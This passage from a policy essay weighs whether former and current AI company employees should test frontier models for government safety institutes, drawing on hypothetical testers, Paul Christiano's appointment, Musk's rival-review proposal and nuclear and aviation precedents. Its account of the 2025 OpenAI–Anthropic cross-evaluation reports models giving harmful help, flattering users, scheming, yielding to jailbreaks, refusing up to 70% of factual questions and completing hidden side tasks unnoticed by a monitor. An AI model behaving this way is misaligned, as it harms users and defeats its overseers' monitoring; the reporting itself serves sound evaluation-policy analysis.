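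The reply works only if the replacements have weaker ties. If CAISI replaced its former company staff with people from nonprofits that share offices with company employees, many of the friendships would remain. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that university researchers, for their part, rely on corporate partnerships for computing power. She wants a network of independent research institutes with their own computing resources and stable funding. A commentary in Fortune (2026) predicts that the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require outside assessments of large developers, would turn independent verification into a field of its own. Either development would give supporters of a bar more suitable candidates, but for now the shortage of testers is a strong argument against a broad one.

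### Whether the public would trust the result

Bak-Coleman argues that independence depends on what a reasonable outsider would think. He quotes METR's own policy, under which the test is whether such a person would have "materially less trust" in an assessment after reading the full details of the staff's conflicts. To show how AI evaluation might look from outside, he imagines an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures" with the same kinds of ties to BP and Shell. Many readers would distrust that evaluator before reading any of its reports.

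Financial regulation offers a precedent. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that independence rules forbid close relationships between auditors and their clients, and that regulators can ban violators from the industry. But these rules concern an auditor's own clients, so they support keeping an evaluator off one company's models more than keeping her out of the field.

The answer to METR's question also depends on the person. Most outsiders would distrust a test of A's model by someone with $2 million in A's shares, and many would have doubts about someone who left A last month. Far fewer would worry about an engineer who left eight years ago and owns no shares. Concern about appearances therefore supports a time-limited bar but does little to justify a lifetime one.

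The public also cares about competence. Kalkar and colleagues report that 56% of Americans surveyed by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, would entrust the development of AI guardrails to "independent subject matter experts". The figure doesn't show whether respondents would consider a former OpenAI engineer independent. But if testers with no industry experience declared a model safe and someone then used it to shut down a hospital, the testers' lack of ties would do little to reassure the public.

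### A researcher who resigned in protest

Suppose Elena worked at company A for four years and resigned eight months ago because she thought it was releasing models recklessly. She has no shares, and she regularly says in interviews that A is a danger to the public. CAISI wants to hire her to test models from A and its rival B.

Some former AI company employees are in roughly this position. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that researchers left Anthropic this year and voiced concerns about AI's existential threats. It also reports that OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni has since said publicly that he worries OpenAI will cut corners on safety.

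The bars would treat Elena as follows:

| Bar | Testing A's model | Testing B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Current ties | Allowed | Allowed |
| Three years | Barred for another 28 months | Barred for another 28 months, or allowed if the bar covers only her former employer |
| Lifetime | Barred permanently | Barred permanently, or allowed if the bar covers only her former employer |

The current-ties bar gives an awkward result for A's model. Elena has publicly criticized A, so if she reports that its model solved fourteen of the twenty tasks, A will say that she found what she wanted to find. A report from a critic that the model solved only six would be unusually convincing, but CAISI cannot choose its tester by assuming the result will be reassuring.

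The wider bars keep Elena off A's model because she worked there, but the problem is that she appears to have made up her mind. A professor who had said the same things in interviews but never worked at A would pass all three bars. Under the three-year bar, Elena could test A's model 28 months from now, even if she were still publicly denouncing the company.

The case for keeping her off B's model is much weaker. She might want B to do well because it competes with A, or she might think that every developer is reckless. Neither follows from her having worked at A, and CAISI could ask her about both. A fixed rule would spare officials from guessing at her motives, as an exclusionist would say, but here CAISI would lose an experienced tester who has no evident reason to favour or harm B.

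CAISI could also use what Elena knows about A without letting her decide the result. She could suggest where to look for weaknesses, as far as her confidentiality agreement allowed, while other people ran and scored the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* would allow recent company staff a similarly narrow role as subcontractors.

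## The case for admitting former company staff under conditions

Supporters of admitting former company staff argue that people learn most of the skills needed to test AI models by working for the companies that build them. If a government bars these people, it has to rely on testers who know less, and a tester who can't draw out a model's abilities may miss a danger, as a biased tester may. Supporters would therefore admit former staff on conditions, such as selling their shares and not testing their former employer's models.

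### How a weak test misses a danger

Anna stopped testing when the model had solved six of twenty hacking tasks, because she owned shares in its developer. Suppose a centre replaces her with Farid, who has no ties to any company but has never worked with a model this capable. He puts in the extra week that Anna skipped, but he doesn't know which tools to connect, and the model still solves six. A skilled tester without a conflict would have got it to solve fourteen, so Farid's report to the government understates the model's abilities as much as Anna's did.

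Their errors would differ over a series of tests. Anna might go easy on one company and test the others properly. Farid would probably underrate every model, which is fairer to the companies but leaves more dangers undetected. His CV shows his inexperience, but his manager can't do much about it if nobody better has applied.

The case for admitting former staff therefore holds even if they are biased, as long as their bias, under the centre's conditions, reduces accuracy less than their replacements' inexperience would. If bias makes a former employee miss one task in fourteen and inexperience makes a replacement miss eight, the centre should hire the former employee. Nobody appears to have measured either effect in AI evaluation.

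The evidence that testers need to have worked for a developer is mixed. Hatheway wants evaluation to be independent of the industry, but writes that most researchers capable of evaluating the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. However, when METR advertised for researchers in 2024, it listed experience at such a company only as a bonus, alongside knowledge of cybersecurity and several other fields. The METR employee who found the hole in Anthropic's monitoring was an outsider who apparently learned enough about the company's systems in three weeks there to find it. Experience at a developer is valuable, but some people can do the work without it if they get good access.

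### How scarce testers are

According to Hatheway, nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, because universities can't match the pay. The private sector includes banks and software firms as well as AI developers, and a new PhD is not yet an experienced tester. The figure is evidence of strong competition for talent, but it doesn't measure how many people could test an advanced model.

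METR's own recruitment is better evidence. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers because of a shortage of talent rather than money, as Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports. METR had about 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. It has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it can probably afford to hire more people if it can find them.

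One METR advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, offered between $286,000 and $503,000. In 2024 METR had offered research scientists between $158,000 and $365,000. The jobs are not identical, but the bottom of the range rose by about 80%. Barnes's complaint about a shortage is more credible because METR was offering so much to end it, though any employer has some reason to make such a complaint.

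A government can't easily match those salaries. The standard US federal pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year, well below the bottom of METR's range. Developers presumably pay at least as much as METR, because the two compete for the same people, and developers can also offer shares. If CAISI paid its testers METR's top salary, its $10 million budget would cover 19 of them and leave almost nothing for computing power.

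The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. Transformer estimates that it has over three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people. Neither institute's vacancies appear to be public. The Associated Press reports that people have been leaving CAISI but does not say how many.

Demand for testers may soon grow. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require yearly audits of developers and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. If the bill covered five developers with one model each, that would mean 15 evaluations a year for a single state. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuous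 auditing "a really intensive ask", though she thought the difficulty could be overcome.

AI models can't yet fill the gap. METR recently asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models can run many tests that people have designed, but a centre still needs people to design useful ones.

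Training more testers, as an exclusionist might suggest, would ease the shortage, but Irwin reports that it may take longer than many people realise. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are drafting a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing while private organisations build up their staff. The government would have to recruit from the same small group of people, so a broad ban on former company staff would do the most damage during that period.

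### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano's is the best-known American appointment of a former company researcher to test models. In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. He was to design and run tests of advanced models, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

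Christiano had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he led research on aligning language models, and had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company set up the trust to help its directors balance shareholders' interests against the public's. He stepped down in April 2024 to take the government job, according to a company statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic said in 2026 that trustees hold no shares in the company and take no part of its profits. If the same terms applied in 2024, he had no shares from the trusteeship to sell.

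He had also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation project became METR. That background was a large part of what qualified him for the job, since very few people had run outside tests of advanced models by 2024.

The US one-year rule on former employers no longer covered his time at OpenAI. Until April 2025, it could have covered his trusteeship and barred him from working on Anthropic's models unless an official authorised him. The department announced no recusals or share sales when it appointed him, though ethics officials may have arranged some privately.

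The reported objections concerned his beliefs. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited at least two anonymous sources who said NIST staff were threatening to resign. The staff reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. VentureBeat reported no complaint about OpenAI or Anthropic.

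The extent of the anger is unclear. VentureBeat did not identify its sources as NIST employees, and the Ars Technica report relayed in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* treated the revolt as a rumour. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But he sympathised with the scientists and said Raimondo should reconsider if an appointment would drive out NIST's best people. No resignations over Christiano appear to have become public.

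He was still advising the institute when he joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. The foundation announced that he would recuse himself in his government role from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. It did not explain why he would also stay off other companies' models. The likely reason is that US law treats an organisation's financial interests as those of its directors. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI could gain from a harsh report on a competitor.

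So CAISI kept an adviser but could no longer have one of its most experienced testers evaluate any model, including those of companies he had never worked for. Nobody has said publicly when he began discussing the seat with OpenAI or when he last worked on an evaluation.

Both sides can cite Christiano's case. The government got more than two years of work from someone whom a lifetime bar would have excluded. But a former OpenAI researcher also took a senior post connected to OpenAI while still advising the government, which is what supporters of exclusion worry about. Still, he does not sound like a loyalist. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

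### Selling shares and staying off a model

The simplest condition is that a tester sells her shares in AI companies. Dana, for example, would have to sell her $2 million of A's shares.

The condition fails when she can't find a permitted buyer. If A restricts sales of its shares, it can control when she becomes eligible to test its models. She could give up the shares, as Burns reportedly did with his Anthropic stock, but few engineers would forgo $2 million, which is at least ten years of federal pay before tax. A blind trust, in which a trustee manages her investments without telling her what he buys or sells, would not help much. She knows the trustee started with A's shares, and he may be no more able to sell them than she was.

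The centre could let her start work but, until she sells, keep her off any test that might affect A's value. That works if the centre also tests cheap open models that don't compete with A's. If it tests only the most advanced models, she may have almost nothing to do.

Recusal from a former employer's models costs the tester no money, but it can make the centre's evaluations less accurate. Suppose company A's models connect to outside tools in an unusual way, and Dana is the only person at the centre who has worked with them. If she is recused, her colleagues may fail to make the connection work and report six solved tasks when she would have found fourteen.

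As a compromise, she could write down what she knows before the test starts and then answer factual questions in writing, while other people choose the tasks, run them and score the model's answers. But she might leave out the most useful trick, intentionally or not, and her confidentiality agreement with A might forbid her from describing it. The centre could ask A for the same information, but A would then be helping to decide how hard the test is.

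### Mixed teams and second readers

A mixed team combines evaluators with different company ties. A test of developer A's model might have one tester who used to work for A, one who used to work for its rival B, and a leader who has worked for neither. The first tester knows how the model works, the second has a reason to look for its faults, and the leader settles their disagreements. This keeps the former A employee's expertise on the team, although it relaxes the recusal rule.

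The leader has to be able to follow the argument. If the tester from A says that another week would achieve nothing, a leader with no industry experience may believe her. The centre can reduce that risk by fixing the amount of work before anyone sees a result and requiring a written reason for stopping early. The testers from A and B might also agree for a bad reason, since both may hope to work in the industry again or think that outsiders exaggerate its dangers.

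A second reader with no ties to a developer can check the work afterwards. She reads the model's transcripts and the draft report, and nobody can issue the report until she has recorded her agreement or objections. She could score Ben's three ambiguous results before seeing his scores.

A second reader would be less useful in Anna's case, because there are no transcripts for the week of work she didn't do. The reader should therefore have the power to order more testing. The reader would also need to know what to ask for, and people with that skill are in short supply. A statistician from another part of NIST might be very good at catching bad scoring but not know which tool Anna should have tried.

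### Declarations and later jobs

The centre could publish testers' ties with each report, as METR promises to do with conflicts it can't remove. A government report could include a sentence such as "one of the three testers left the developer seven months ago and owns no shares in it". The report wouldn't need to name the tester, who might receive threats or many job offers if identified.

Publishing testers' ties to AI companies would at least let a developer challenge an unsuitable tester. Studies of other professions address the separate question of whether disclosure makes judgements more accurate. Disclosure doesn't help readers when the government keeps the whole report secret, as it has done with recent CAISI assessments. In those cases, someone inside the government would need to check the declarations.

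The last condition limits which jobs testers can take later. A centre could require testers to wait a year before joining any company whose models they had tested or whose competitors' secrets they had seen. This would protect the secrets Clara learned about a rival's model and give testers less hope of a quick reward for a favourable report.

A one-year wait before testers could join a company whose models they had tested would also put off recruits. Someone who tests models from five leading developers would be barred from all five, the employers most likely to want her. The government could pay testers during the wait, but a $200,000 salary would take 2% of CAISI's annual budget for each one who left. The restriction would probably need a new law in the United States.

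The limit would not suit staff on loan, who remain employed by their companies. A centre that borrowed Clara would have to ask her employer to keep her off competing work when she returned, and it could not easily check whether the employer did.

### Ten testers and three models

Suppose a centre has ten testers. Three came from developer A, three from developer B, and four have never worked for a developer. The six former employees have all sold their shares, and two of the three from each company left within the last two years. This month the centre has to test one model each from A, B and developer C. Each test needs three people full time.

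| Rule | Testers for A's model | Testers for B's model | Testers for C's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal from a former employer's models | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Two-year bar on all evaluation work | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total bar on former company staff | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under recusal, the centre can run all three tests at once with nine people and have a tenth free. Under the two-year bar it can run only two at once, and the third has to wait a month. A total bar leaves enough people for one test at a time, so the last model waits two months. If the developers refuse to wait, the centre can divide its four testers among the three models, but each model gets less than half the work it needs.

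The table appears to show enough testers under recusal, but both ways of assigning the four without ties have drawbacks. The centre could put one of them on each model and use the fourth as a second reader for all three. Two of the three people testing A's model would then be former B staff, and two of the three testing B's would be former A staff. The centre could instead put two testers without ties on A's model and two on B's, which would give them a majority on both. That would leave nobody without ties to act as second reader, and everyone testing C's model would have worked for one of its competitors.

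The table also treats all testers as equal. Under recusal, seven people can test A's model, but none of them has worked at A. The two-year bar excludes the four people who left most recently and probably know the newest systems best. Newsroom America reports that in METR's original measurements, the length of tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months. At that pace, it would grow 64-fold during a two-year wait. A tester's general skill would become outdated much more slowly, but her knowledge of particular models could be nearly useless by the time she was allowed to use it.

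A total bar would not reduce the centre's testing capacity if, as an exclusionist would propose, it replaced the six people it lost with equally good testers without ties. METR's difficulties suggest that it could not do so by next month. But a larger institute might manage without testers who have ties. If it had 100 testers in the same proportions, a total bar would leave 40, which is 31 more than it needs to run all three tests. The scarcity argument is therefore stronger for CAISI than for UK AISI, unless the latter, being larger, also has many more models to test.

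## Company employees testing rival companies' models

A government short of testers could borrow employees from AI developers to test rival companies' models. These employees would know the newest systems well, but they would have stronger conflicts of interest than former staff because a developer would still be paying them or expecting them back. The best evidence on how they might behave comes from an exercise that two developers ran without government involvement.

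### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. All the models were already on sale, and the testers reached them through the API, the interface that outside programmers use. To let the tests run, each company loosened some of the filters around its own models. Both published their results on 27 August.

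Anthropic mainly wanted to see what harmful things OpenAI's models would try to do if they had the chance. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how a version of Claude played the user in long simulated conversations with four OpenAI models. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without any sign of which model it was scoring.

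In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and often gave detailed help with plainly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Anthropic also tested whether models could carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, though most of the gap came from how well each model worked with Anthropic's test software.

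OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas. The Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when these conflicted with a user's. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often but made more things up. In tests for scheming, such as deceiving the user, Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least.

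Neither company used the exercise to make its competitor look bad. Anthropic reported that a competitor's model was at least as good as its own, and OpenAI ranked Claude first in one area. This is some evidence that rivals can test each other fairly, though outsiders can't tell whether the testers were fair or just polite. Little was at stake, since neither report could delay a launch and OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time the reports came out. The companies also exchanged results before publishing, so each knew that the other was about to report on its models.

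The exercise also showed that skilled engineers can struggle with an unfamiliar model. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and in most tests the software did not use OpenAI's method for connecting models to tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. Bowman and colleagues blame these errors almost entirely on the setup. They also had no access to the models' private reasoning. People attacking OpenAI's own models had written some of the prompts OpenAI used, so those prompts might miss weaknesses specific to Claude. Both companies warned against exact comparisons.

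A rival's engineer could therefore underrate a model as Farid did, because she doesn't know which tools to connect. The model's developer could help her, but would then have some influence over the test.

### A second agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published another exchange since, but The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that they had been negotiating one. Under the proposed contract, each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data, according to 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*.

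It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic signed an agreement to test each other's models. SBS reported in *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* that the talks took place early in the year, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and that both companies declined to comment. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reported that they were still negotiating in September.

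Such a deal would be much less useful to a government if it excluded unreleased models, because the government would rather learn about a model's dangers before the public can use it. Sharing unreleased models would be new for the industry. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but they do not give one another early access to models, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

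### Musk's proposal

In July 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, told The Economist that competitors should get a week or two to examine each new model before its release. Under his proposal, governments would step in only if a developer failed to deal with a serious problem. Chinese developers would also take part, and testers would report risks to Washington and Beijing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Risks*.

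Musk repeated the idea at a conference in mid-September. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies. Each would run its own tests on the others' models and warn of anything worrying it found. He thought the threat of civil or criminal claims would make developers take such warnings seriously, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026).

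Musk compared his plan to Hollywood's film ratings, which the industry set up to avoid government censorship. Those ratings come from a board of parents who are barred from having other ties to the film industry, not from rival studios. The comparison therefore supports excluding company employees more than it supports using them.

None of xAI's competitors had agreed to the plan when Musk presented it in September. Curi reported that some people thought it unlikely because the leading companies compete so fiercely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported embedded evaluators instead. Musk believed China would probably agree to his plan, according to Digi24's *Companiile americane și chineze de IA, față în față*. But experts doubted that the American and Chinese presidents would reach a sweeping AI deal when they met that month, according to *Musk calls for cooperation between US,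 China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026).

The White House did not publicly adopt the plan, though it wanted the industry to police itself. An official told Curi that the top companies first had to agree on what they wanted.

Musk also has an interest in the outcome. He says Anthropic and OpenAI lead the industry, so xAI would probably learn more from two weeks with their models than they would from two weeks with xAI's. That gives both companies a good reason to refuse, though it doesn't make the plan a bad one.

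### Why rivals might make good testers

Musk argues that government officials who don't build advanced models will find it hard to judge whether one is safe to release. Engineers at rival developers build such models and have spent months looking for the same kinds of faults in their own.

Employees of rival companies have a motive to test thoroughly. If an engineer from developer B tests developer A's model, her employer may gain customers from every fault she finds, so she has a reason to spend an extra week testing.

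Several rivals would also bring different tests. Suppose A's model has a hidden flaw, and each of four rivals has a 40% chance of finding it. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 87%. If all four use much the same tests, it could be close to 40%. The 2025 exercise suggests that the tests overlap only partly. OpenAI found that Anthropic tested for some unusual things, such as whether a model would report its user's wrongdoing to outsiders.

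### Exaggeration and leniency

The same motive could lead a tester to exaggerate, as Ben did with his three ambiguous results. An engineer still employed by a rival developer would have even more reason to exaggerate. The evaluated developer could rerun the test and show that she was wrong, but if that took ten days just before a launch, it could delay the launch by as long.

Leniency is probably the greater danger, because it is harder to detect. Suppose a harsh report costs the evaluated developer $100 million in delayed sales and earns the tester's employer $20 million from customers who switch. Companies A and B would each lose a net $80 million if they reported harshly on each other's models, and nothing if both were lenient. They can arrive at leniency without discussing it, because A can be lenient on B's model in March and see how B treats A's model in June.

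A government could make such an understanding harder to keep up. It could choose who tests whose model and not tell developers which company's employees are testing theirs, so that A wouldn't know whom to reward or punish. It could also have two rivals test the same model separately, or occasionally give testers a model with a flaw the government already knows about. If B's engineers miss a flaw that they routinely find in their own models, the government should ask why.

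### Trade secrets and competition law

李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* reports that when the conference host asked Musk whether companies would use the tests to steal from each other, he replied that the logs would show it. His answer is fair for distillation (training one model on another's answers), which usually takes a great many queries, but poor for what an engineer remembers. Clara, on loan from a rival, might have needed only a few dozen ordinary questions to learn that an unreleased model was unusually good at chemistry. Those questions would not look like theft in the logs, but her employer could change its research plans because of what she learned.

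The proposed contract between OpenAI and Anthropic would not have solved this problem either, because engineers can remember what they learned even after their company deletes the data. Developers worry about leaks even when the testers don't work for a competitor. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI feared that outside evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to stop evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time, as Clara would if she tested one developer's model while employed by another.

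Competition law is a further obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling a rival about a flaw in its model probably wouldn't break this law. The risk is greater if the testers also learn prices and launch dates. It is greater still if the companies agree that none of them may release a model until its rivals approve, because each could then delay its competitors' products.

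In September, four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company over an alleged agreement to slow AI development (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The suit is not about testing, but the plaintiffs based it on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace. Lawyers who have read the complaint may well advise their clients to stay away from Musk's plan.

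A government testing centre could reduce both risks by acting as an intermediary between the companies. Borrowed engineers would report only to the centre, which would tell A, but not B, about the flaws in A's model. Each company would deal with the government separately, so the companies would have nothing to agree on. They could also ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would object to the arrangement.

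### How a government could screen borrowed staff

No government appears to have a screening rule specifically for people who test models made by their employer's rivals. The EU effectively keeps such people out by requiring its outside experts to be independent of every AI provider. The United States would apply its general ethics law, under which Clara might need a waiver if testing A's model could affect the value of her employer, B.

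A government that wanted to borrow Clara would therefore have to write most of the terms itself. It should start by choosing who is lent, because B might send its most loyal engineer or someone to gather information about A. During the loan, Clara's pay should not depend on B's profits or on her manager's opinion of her reports.

She would also need to sign a confidentiality agreement with A as well as the government, so that A can sue her if she breaks it and doesn't have to rely on officials to act. Since leaks are hard to prove, the government should also limit what she sees. She could work on the centre's computers, with access to the model's answers but not to its code or A's launch plans.

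During the loan, B would also have to keep the engineer from any contact with colleagues working on competing models. Afterwards, she might spend six months on something unrelated, such as B's billing software. A longer wait would protect A better, but B would lose more of the engineer's most useful work, so it might lend only people it could spare.

Full security clearances often take months, but Musk would give testers a week or two with each model. A centre would therefore need a pool of engineers who had already been cleared, even if it used only a few of them in any month.

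Nationality could rule out many candidates. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 covered every foreign person, even those living in the United States, so the company had to shut out its own foreign employees. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* also warns that a test of a model's knowledge of weapons or hacking could release controlled information to whoever runs it. An engineer from a Chinese developer could therefore cause a breach of export law just by reading the answers. This is a serious problem for Musk's plan, because he wants rivals to look for dangerous knowledge above all.

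The article recommends a published framework for vetting foreign staff according to risk. Under that framework, a government could let a foreign engineer test whether a model deceives its users but keep her off tests involving nerve agents. An employee of a Chinese company would probably fail an American security check for either job.

### Tech Force and Detachment 201

The US government has already brought in technology company employees for other work. In December 2025 it launched the US Tech Force to hire about 1,000 technologists for roughly two years. Most were to be early in their careers, but partner companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, could also send experienced managers on leave. These managers would become full-time federal employees. The head of the federal personnel office reportedly said they could keep their company shares.

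Permission to keep shares does not exempt anyone from the criminal conflict-of-interest law. A manager on leave from OpenAI could modernise a tax database while holding $2 million in OpenAI stock, because the database has little effect on the company. She could not test OpenAI's models, and probably not those of a close competitor. Selling the shares would not remove the conflict if OpenAI had promised to take her back, because the law also covers arrangements for future employment. The Tech Force terms are reasonable for most government technology jobs but unsuitable for testing AI models.

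In June 2025, the Army created Detachment 201 and made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir, OpenAI's chief product officer at the time, and a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company. They were to serve about 120 hours a year and could keep their company jobs. They reportedly agreed not to share information with their employers or work on projects that could benefit them financially.

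Those promises are hard to apply to people with such broad business interests. Within days of the ceremony, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. There is no evidence that the product chief was involved. But OpenAI might benefit if he advised the Army to use more AI, even if he didn't name a company.

A tester could not easily keep the same promises as an executive, who can advise on recruitment or training and avoid subjects that affect his employer. If Clara tests a direct competitor's model, almost any serious finding could benefit her employer. Neither programme appears to have supplied testers for AI models, so neither has had to decide how to handle this conflict.

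### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

American nuclear power companies have reviewed one another's plants for more than four decades. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes INPO staff as well as engineers and operators from other companies' plants. They watch people at work, inspect equipment and grade the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

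INPO gives the results to the plant's owner and shares the grades privately with other chief executives, but it doesn't make the reports public. The industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs the owner money. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules over the same period.

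Nuclear plant owners have unusually good reasons to review each other honestly. In 1979 most of them were local monopolies, so a company in Ohio gained no customers if a plant in Georgia closed, but an accident at either could turn the public against both. Federal law also requires all owners to help pay for a major accident at any plant, at more than $150 million per reactor, so an engineer who overlooks a fault at another company's plant could cost her own employer a lot of money.

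AI developers, by contrast, sell to the same customers, and no law makes one developer pay for the damage that a rival's model does. They share some risks, since a disaster caused by one model could bring strict regulation for everyone. But a developer might also expect to win the rival's customers after a disaster, which would weaken its interest in preventing one.

INPO has also had failures. It criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting them to change. The regulator closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the owner replaced its leaders only after the closure. INPO's teams had also regularly visited the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers there found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining.

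The Peach Bottom case supports Musk's view that a government should step in when a company ignores its peers. But the nuclear regulator had its own inspectors at the plant and the legal power to close it, while CAISI has no power to stop a release. If CAISI relied entirely on rival companies for information, it would also have trouble telling a real warning from an attempt to delay a competitor.

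### Boeing employees who checked Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took a greater risk by letting some Boeing engineers decide, on the agency's behalf, whether parts of Boeing's own aircraft met safety rules. Boeing paid these engineers, and from 2009 it also selected and managed them. About 1,500 people eventually did this work, and an FAA office of roughly 45 oversaw them.

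The FAA delegated more of the approval work to Boeing as the company developed the 737 MAX. The agency divided its approval process into plans, each covering some part of the aircraft. Early on, it delegated 28 of 87 plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and the FAA's engineers never had complete information about the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

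In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and he judged that the result would have been catastrophic. A congressional investigation found that several of the engineers acting for the FAA knew about the session but did not tell the agency. In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

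Testing between rivals would avoid Boeing's most obvious conflict, because nobody would judge her own employer's product. But a borrowed tester's career would still depend on her employer. Suppose Clara, who works for B, finds that A's model will help users attack a power grid if they phrase the request as a school exercise. She knows that B's next model has the same weakness. If she reports it, the centre will probably test B's model for it too, and B may have to postpone its launch. She could stay silent about A to protect B, and a rule that only kept her off B's models would not prevent this.

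In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the aviation company engineers who act on its behalf and to give them FAA advisers. It also made it unlawful for the engineers' managers to interfere with their work. A centre that borrowed Clara could copy all three measures, but it would also need a skilled second reader on its permanent staff to notice if she stopped testing too early.

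## What studies of other inspectors and auditors show

The dispute over whether to exclude testers with ties to AI companies is partly about facts. The two sides disagree about whether ties change what testers report, which ties do, and whether remedies such as disclosure work. Nobody appears to have measured any of this among people who evaluate AI models. Researchers have studied pollution auditors, patent examiners, credit-rating analysts, government lawyers and the doctors who vote on new drugs, and their results differ widely.

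### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence is about how auditors are paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat required highly polluting plants to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their pollution in three seasons of the year and reported to the regulator.

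The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants to follow new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid all the auditors the same fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges remeasured a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the engineers'.

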